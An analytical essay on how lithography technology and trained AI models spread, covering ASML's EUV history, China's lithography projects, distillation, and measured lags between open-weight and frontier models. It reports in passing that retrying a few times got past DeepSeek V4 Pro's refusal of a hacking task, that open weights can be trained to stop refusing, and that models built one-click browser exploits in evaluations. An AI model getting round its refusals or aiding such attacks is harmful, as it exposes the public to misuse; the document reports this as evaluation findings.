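In 2001 ASML and Nikon were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine that didn't exist yet. By 2010 the price was $120 million. Reuters now gives about $250 million, and heise online's *Lithography systems* gives 170 million to 200 million euros for a standard machine and around 350 million for the newest "high-NA" type (numerical aperture 0.55). Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. By 2012 ASML was running short of cash, so it sold shares to its biggest customers to pay for EUV development. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each.

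Reuters dates ASML's first working EUV prototype to 2001. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's website, the company only assigned a small team to build a prototype that year, and it shipped the first two in 2006. The first commercial products followed in 2019, 18 years after the prototype by Reuters's date and 13 by Hofman's. Jos Benschop, who had started the programme at ASML, once predicted volume production for 2006. The light source caused the longest delay, as it needed 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers also had to improve their masks, chemicals and design software to suit the new light.

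American policy also helped remove the Japanese competitors. The largest consortium, EUV LLC, paid American government laboratories $250 million for research, most of it from Intel. The government would not let the consortium license the results to Japanese lithography firms, but it let ASML join in 1999 in return for promises that included buying 55 percent of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. The consortium's former head later wrote that excluding the Japanese firms had prevented real competition in EUV.

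Even so, Nikon had some of the best lens makers in the world, Japanese government support and years of its own EUV research, and it could buy parts from the same suppliers as ASML. Exclusion from American research made its work harder, but Nikon stopped because of the cost. A second supplier would have had to spend billions to share a small market. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*, and spent 4.7 billion euros on research and development across all its products.

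Nikon left because it could not see a profit. The Chinese government doesn't need one, just as Stalin didn't need his uranium mines to be profitable. So Nikon's exit is better evidence that the task is hard than that a determined state would give up.

### What the Dutch and American governments withhold

The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018, and in 2022 it restricted China's access to a much wider range of chipmaking technology. The Dutch government also limited exports of some DUV machines in 2023, and added certain machines for measuring and inspecting wafers in January 2025. Since November 2025 the European Union has required a licence for exports of immersion DUV machines from any member state.

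China still bought 33 percent of the systems ASML sold in 2025, down from 41 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Most were DUV machines that export rules allow. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, so a ban on new sales would leave Chinese factories with a large stock of working machines. A ban on servicing would hurt them more, because the machines need spare parts and regular adjustment.

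The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict servicing too. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American rules on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. In November the Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners." Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

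ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his logic is sound, if incomplete. A Chinese chipmaker has little reason to try an unproven domestic machine when it can buy a proven one from ASML. However, three people close to China's programme told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Controls can both worsen a country's chips now and strengthen its machine industry later. China began its current effort to build an EUV machine, and to recruit chip experts from abroad, in about 2019, soon after the pressure on the Netherlands began.

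### Making newer chips on older machines

A chipmaker without EUV can still make advanced chips, mainly through multiple patterning. The name "7-nanometre" is a marketing label, and the narrowest wires in such a chip are about 20 nanometres wide. That is about half the narrowest width an immersion DUV machine can print in one exposure, but the machine can print every second wire with one mask and then fill in the wires between them with another. By 2010 chipmakers were using multiple exposures to print 22-nanometre features with 193-nanometre light, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*.

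The drawback of using DUV instead of EUV is the number of steps. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. The wafer passes through lithography machines almost four times as often, and most of the extra passes also need more etching and coating. Each pass is another chance to misplace a pattern. If every lithography step ruined 1 percent of the chips, nine steps would leave 91 percent of them working and 34 steps would leave 71 percent. At 2 percent per step, the shares would be 83 and 50 percent.

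Multiple patterning is a proven method. TSMC used it with DUV machines alone to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and soon afterwards moved some layers to EUV to reduce the number of steps. Intel relied heavily on multiple patterning for a comparable process and reached volume production about three years late.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has gone further than many people expected with DUV machines bought from ASML. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, and in 2023 it found a better one in a Huawei phone. In December 2025 it found a third generation in another Huawei phone. SMIC had packed the parts more tightly than before, but not as tightly as TSMC and Samsung do in their 5-nanometre processes.

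| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre class | 2018, with DUV | 2021 or 2022, with DUV | 3 to 4 |
| 5-nanometre class | 2020, with EUV | 2025, with DUV, and less dense | 5 or more |

So the lag in production has grown with each generation, as one would expect when the follower's substitute is harder to use for finer patterns. SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC makes, at about 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw, so this figure would not apply to SMIC's phone chips, which are smaller.

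As of July 2026, SMIC is among the first customers for immersion machines built in China. These machines need more testing, so SMIC's most advanced production still depends on the ASML machines it already has.

### China's immersion machines

Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the maker in July 2026 as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had never publicly discussed its work. It was founded in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has absorbed teams from two older Chinese lithography firms, one of which had begun testing a DUV prototype the year before.

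The Information, an American technology news outlet, reported that the manufacturer would make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial deployment. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

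China's own demand is probably a better comparison than ASML's output. ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, and about 108 of them, a third, went to China. Those included simpler models as well as immersion machines, but 20 domestic machines in 2027 would replace less than a fifth of the 108, even if the domestic machines worked equally well.

The Chinese machines probably won't perform as well as ASML's. Potkin's source said the Chinese machine was far from matching ASML's competing models. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is not the same as making machines fit for high-volume manufacturing. A factory needs a machine that places patterns accurately on thousands of wafers in a row, quickly and with few breakdowns. ASML was selling immersion machines for mass production by the mid-2000s, about twenty years before the Chinese ones.

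Past announcements are also a reason for caution. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor and EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls the excitement a few years ago when China claimed to have developed a machine using 193-nanometre light. He has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

The EUV machine is a separate and more secret project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year and that it was generating EUV light. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and research institutes with thousands of engineers.

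Most of what the project needed from ASML came through people and old parts. The team includes former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, whom recruiters offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One was surprised to receive an identification card in a false name along with his bonus, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. People familiar with the project said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

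Iraq's centrifuge programme made little progress until experienced German engineers arrived, and the Shenzhen project seems to have benefited from experienced engineers too. ASML can do little to prevent this. The company won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing.

The project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and older ASML lithography machines were on sale at Chinese auctions as recently as October 2025. To give new engineers the hands-on knowledge that documents leave out, the project has about 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together. A camera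 films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus.

The mirrors are much harder to get this way. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun got its own optical system working well enough to make the machine operational, but the optics need a lot of refinement. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype is many times larger because the team failed to match that size and enlarged it to get more power.

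Second-hand parts can help a team build one prototype and learn from it, but they can't supply a production line, which needs hundreds of copies of the same part, all made to the same standard. China needs its own versions of Zeiss and Trumpf to produce parts at that scale.

### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim that 90 percent of the light source is Chinese-made, and puts mass production three to five years away.

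Each layer of a chip needs a certain dose of light, which is the energy that falls on each square centimetre. Energy is power multiplied by time. If the rest of the machine stays the same, a source with half the power therefore takes twice as long, and the exposure time at 15 watts is longer than at P watts by a factor of P ÷ 15:

| Source to compare | Power in watts | Exposure time at 15 watts |
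|---|---|---|
| The source that made ASML's machines productive enough for factories | 250 | 17 times as long |
| ASML's most powerful source in production machines, 2026 | 600 | 40 times as long |
| ASML's laboratory demonstration, planned for production by 2030 | 1,000 | 67 times as long |

The first row understates the gap in 2026, because ASML has since more than doubled the power of its light sources. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) gives 600 watts for the strongest source in industrial use, on high-NA machines. TechSpot gives the same figure for ASML's latest production models in general, which expose about 220 wafers an hour.

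At that speed, ASML's machine finishes a wafer every 16 seconds. If it spends half of that time exposing the wafer and half moving it, the same machine with a 15-watt source would need 320 seconds of exposure instead of eight, and would finish about 11 wafers an hour. If ASML's machine spends nearly all 16 seconds on exposure, the 15-watt version would finish only five or six. Both estimates generously assume that everything else in the machine, including the mirrors, is as good as ASML's.

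*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Langdao product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running, though the page may describe a different model from the one on display. If those figures are right, the source turns about 1.5 percent of its laser power into EUV light. ASML's source converts about the same share, producing 600 watts of light with a laser of up to 40 kilowatts. The comparison is rough, since the two companies may measure output at different points, but it suggests that Langdao mostly lacks a more powerful laser and a chamber that can withstand it. ASML's early EUV machines had sources of roughly 10 watts in 2011, and the company did not reach 250 watts until 2017.

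A different kind of light source might avoid some of these problems, as the centrifuge avoided the need for a huge diffusion plant. At least three companies outside China are working on alternatives to ASML's tin droplets. Van Gerven thinks they will have to beat ASML on efficiency or cost now that ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts. A Chinese alternative would face an easier test, because Chinese chipmakers can't buy from ASML. But many next-generation methods have failed. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV behind three rivals, none of which ever went into mass production.

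### Prototype, production machine and output at scale

A prototype shows only that the physics works in one laboratory, though news reports often treat it as nearly a product. A production machine has to run for years in a customer's factory, exposing wafers fast enough to justify its floor space. Output at scale means building dozens of these machines a year, with suppliers who can keep up. ASML needed more than a decade to get from a prototype to output at scale.

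| Stage | ASML's EUV | China's immersion DUV | China's EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | Shipped in 2006 | In testing in 2025 | Early 2025 |
| First test chips | 2008 | Not public | None by December 2025; official target 2028, insiders expect 2030 |
| Production machine | Shipped in 2013, in commercial products from 2019 | Production began by July 2026, but more testing needed | None |
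| Output at scale | 48 machines sold in 2025 | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 | None |

If China moved at ASML's pace from its early 2025 prototype, it would make test chips in 2027, ship a production machine in 2032 and have commercial products in 2038. The official target of working chips by 2028 is therefore no faster than ASML's pace, and the insiders' estimate of 2030 is slower.

Those dates can't be compared directly with sceptics' forecasts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, October 2026) reported that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Viable here means fit for commercial chipmaking, whereas the 2028 target is to make chips on the prototype, so China could meet its target even if the sceptics are right.

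Ahn compares Langdao's source to one from the South Korean firm Esol, which makes light sources for inspecting chips. He says Korea could also announce that one of its companies had printed a pattern with EUV light, but that this would mean little for commercial production. He suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls are pointless and should end. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, says state-backed projects also have to show results to keep their funding. These motives are a good reason to discount the October display, but they apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which the government kept secret.

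Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, is more confident. He told Reuters that a Chinese machine is "technically feasible, it's just a question of timeline." ASML spent years not knowing whether EUV would work, and in 2005 one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever use it to print wafers for profit. Chinese engineers know that it works and roughly how. They also have former ASML staff and a government willing to pay.

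On the other hand, ASML could buy its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, and the world's three leading chipmakers paid for its research and tested its machines. China has to create the suppliers at the same time as the machine. Its aircraft engines are a fair precedent for how long that can take. China has more reason to hurry this time, because it could buy Russian engines while it learned to make its own, but it can't buy an EUV machine from anyone.

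ASML expects its high-NA machines to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027 and its standard machines to expose about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. The Shenzhen insiders expect their first working chips in 2030.

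## How fast do AI methods and trained models spread?

Trained AI models spread much faster than the machines that make their chips. By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, could do what the best closed models had done three to eight months earlier. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access.

AI methods and models usually spread in two steps. An American company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a better model and sells access to it. Rivals, in recent years mostly Chinese, then learn to train a similar one, and many of them publish the weights. Knowledge and production spread first to a few well-funded laboratories, and everyone else can use the result only after that.

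### Papers and people

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and every laboratory was free to use it. The leading companies have published much less since then. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

Keeping methods secret has not delayed competitors for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on how to train one. By comparison, the American firms in Mansfield's survey needed about a year to learn in detail how a rival's product worked.

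*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading models of each period on benchmarks, which are standard tests. On the combined score, R1 started 12.1 points behind the closed frontier, and an updated R1 eliminated that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. Rivals also had hints about what OpenAI was doing, because it had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct reasoning step and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that think ahead.

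Papers on AI models usually leave out the failures that happened during training. Meta made an exception in 2022, when it published the logbook of the engineers who trained its OPT model. Faulty hardware alone had forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Engineers take this kind of experience with them when they change jobs, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that forbid joining a competitor.

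Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and by the end of that year it had released one of the best open-weight models of the time. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher, Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist.

One person can probably take away a larger share of an AI laboratory's knowledge than of an aircraft maker's. The R1 paper lists about 200 authors, while more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. But people who leave can't take the laboratory's data or computers with them, and their knowledge goes out of date as the laboratory moves on. China's progress also doesn't seem to depend on people who leave foreign laboratories. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied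 or worked abroad. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight release lets others copy the trained model itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can then no longer watch for misuse or ban users. Anyone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but trying again a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

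Open models are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies also build products on open models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American firm Cursor made its own coding model by further training a Chinese open-weight one.

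Attackers can do the same. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built one-click takeover attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Downloading a model's weights doesn't provide the training data, the skill to train a successor, or the computers needed to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up with the frontier, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they did so within a year.

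People may also ignore a model that is free to download. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 did, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 Chinese models were much more popular. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. No other model there processed as many.

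### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described in 2015, the weaker model learns from the probabilities that the stronger one gives to every possible answer. A rival company that pays for access to a model normally sees only the finished text, so it has less to work with. It can write many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model score its own model's answers, and use the scores as rewards in training.

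In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

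None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had responded to a similar charge from OpenAI. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. That reply was to OpenAI and concerned an earlier model, so it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used Claude.

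Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses and account data that outsiders can't check. It also has a conflict of interest, since it competes with these companies and cited the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on chips. Still, the volume of traffic it describes would be hard to explain as ordinary use, at least for MiniMax and Moonshot.

The 16 million alleged exchanges were too few to replace the first and longest stage of training. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-72B model. They could matter much more in the later stages, when a developer teaches the model to carry out tasks from a smaller number of good examples. DeepSeek's share, about 1 percent of the exchanges, is too small to explain much about its models.

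Distillation does not pass on the stronger model's design or skills that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI and others hide most of their models' raw reasoning from customers, partly to keep rivals from copying it. A company that relies on distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can narrow a gap but will struggle to take the lead.

### Stolen weights

A thief who stole the weights of a closed model would need only the chips to run it. A closed model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes from Pentagon servers, but China still had to learn how to build the aircraft.

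No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, though a government that had stolen them would have good reason to keep it secret. The best-known leak involved weaker models. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online.

Someone who stole a model's weights would not get the training data, training software or staff. A laboratory six months behind the leader would save about six months, but it would fall behind again when the leader released its next model. A government or criminal group that could not train a competitive model at all would gain far more.

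### Turning test scores into months

To say how far behind a model is, a tester needs a scale of ability and a way of converting a gap on that scale into time. Epoch AI and CAISI both build the scale with item response theory, a method from school examinations. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

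A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and scored it at 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

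Most testers convert this gap into time by asking how long ago the leader reached the score that the follower has now. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the counting rule. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI matched the best open-weight model with the latest closed frontier model that was not significantly better, which gave an average lag of four months. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier rises about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

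Measuring the lag on the day a model comes out also understates how far behind the follower is on average. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each matching the frontier of three months before. The company is three months behind on release day and seven months behind just before the next release, so it averages five months behind.

### The measured lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average. Over nearly the same period, it estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months. Two differences probably explain most of the gap between these estimates. The second study used a stricter rule, counting two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. The first study also counts Meta's LLaMA models, which are American and open-weight, as followers, but the second does not.

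The most recent estimates of the lag, from autumn 2026, still varied. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so an American company with easier access to chips trailed a Chinese one.

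Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that it matched a model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

| Tester | Published | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, average since 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
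| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five subjects | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on two general indexes | About 1.5 and about 5 |
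| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, questions about photographs of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 3 and 6 |

The lag has clearly shortened since 2023. A Chinese model first overtook GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, and every later lag in the table is eight months or less. The trend since 2025 is much less clear. UK AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks shrank from 6–10 months for models released in 2025 to 4–7 months. CAISI's charts show the United States pulling further ahead. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed about the same.

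Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of "agents", models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But they also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher, stayed ahead of open models for six months. The halving depends on which model one treats as the start of the era, and three eras are too few to establish a trend.

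China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reports the smallest gap. It cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind American ones after a DeepSeek release in September 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. This percentage can't be read as a length of time, because top scores on an old test are close together and a small difference may take a long time to close. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that the gap had narrowed to two or three months, which is shorter than nearly every measurement in the table.

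### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it was near the top of several public rankings. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out 37 days before K3, on 12. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on a ranking for designing web pages.

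scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked at how Moonshot had made up its list. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents. The Artificial Analysis index also gives more than half its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. On that index K3 was about a month and a half behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, which takes account of how hard each test is, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On a set of difficult mathematics problems it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

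A week after the announcement, the British and American governments published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main exercise, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

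The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The best American models got as far as running their own code on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

K3 did worse on the governments' test than in the rankings, but the result doesn't show that the country's models are years behind. K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the best American models finished in six or seven of theirs. K3 was about five months behind on this task too, judging by Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 and averaged 16 steps on the same network in an earlier British test. The frontier had advanced since then, and UK AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it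 had ever seen.

The exercise itself had three limitations. It had no defenders, it did not penalise models for setting off alarms, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do.

### Skill, distillation or practice on the test

People who accept K3's scores still disagree about how Moonshot got them. The simplest explanation is good research. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful to a laboratory doing its own research. It also got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the network attack test, which Moonshot probably couldn't rehearse.

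Moonshot may also have gained some of K3's ability by making the model larger. scaling01 cites the head of Cursor as saying that some of the American models K3 competed with had about 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as K3. A model that needs twice the parameters for the same result is a smaller achievement than its ranking suggests, and it costs more to run.

The evidence for distillation is Anthropic's count of exchanges and some suggestive timing. scaling01 found that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, although American companies had more chips and better models to help with the work. scaling01 doesn't put much weight on this finding. Followers may improve more easily because leaders have already shown what works, and scaling01 had selected the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. Outsiders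 can't see the training data, so a model that learned from Claude's answers could look exactly like one that a skilled team trained independently.

Developers can also tune a model to the tests. Cloutier and colleagues explain that they can build training exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones, plausibly for this reason. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern:

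| Test | Could developers have seen the tasks? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics competition, 2024 | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | Probably not | 79% | 46% |

V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them based on DeepSeek's results.

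The table may reflect easier public tests as well as tuning. Strong models all score well on the public tests, which hides differences that a harder test would reveal. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 fell from 79 percent on the public software test to 60 percent on the private one, a smaller drop than DeepSeek's. Tuning and easy tests together probably account for most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. They don't explain why Chinese companies also reach last year's frontier on private tests, which takes real skill, distillation or both.

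Some Chinese experts are more cautious about China's progress than the rankings would suggest. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China needed more breakthroughs of its own, beyond improving on existing approaches.

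### What release dates hide

All these lags are measured from one public release to another, but a model exists before the public can use it. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and selected organisations access in April, but it did not sell a model of that class to the general public until Fable 5 came out in June.

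If followers release their models sooner after training than leaders do, the true gap between laboratories is longer than the gap between releases. Cloutier and colleagues reply that the delay between training and release is not new, and that it was about four months from the end of training for Mythos to the release of Fable 5, compared with seven for GPT-4. That is a good answer to the claim that longer safety testing explains the recent catching up, but the gap between releases still leaves out part of the lag.

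Counting backward also doesn't show how far ahead the best model is. When Moonshot announced K3, Mythos Preview was already 100 days old, and K3 scored well below it. Mythos Preview doesn't affect the backward count, which measures only how long ago the leader passed K3's score. Forward counting estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. This is more useful to a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare, but it requires a forecast.

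scaling01 extended the trend lines on Epoch's index and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after it appeared. The plausible range ran from about nine months to 14. The same model could therefore be a month and a half behind on one index, five months behind on another, and part of a group that was 11 months behind when counted forward.

The big American releases of November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, leave the backward lags unchanged and restart the forward count. Ahmed (2026) warned that month in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, unfinished domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

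Z.ai's chief executive predicted in June 2026 that a GLM model would reach the Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027, less than nine months after Mythos Preview, as reported in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). scaling01's trend line gives almost the same date for Z.ai, 31 December 2026, and 23 December for Moonshot.

Moonshot may have reached Fable 5's level early on general benchmarks. Its 93-day lag on 3 December suggests that it matched a frontier score from about the start of September, nearly three months after Fable 5 came out. The simulated network would be a harder test for K3.1 Pro, since K3 stopped an average of 15 steps short of the end.

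## Who has the computing power, and can others get it?

At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, roughly five million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies.

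Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different things:

| What the estimate counts | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | October 2026 | About 10% |
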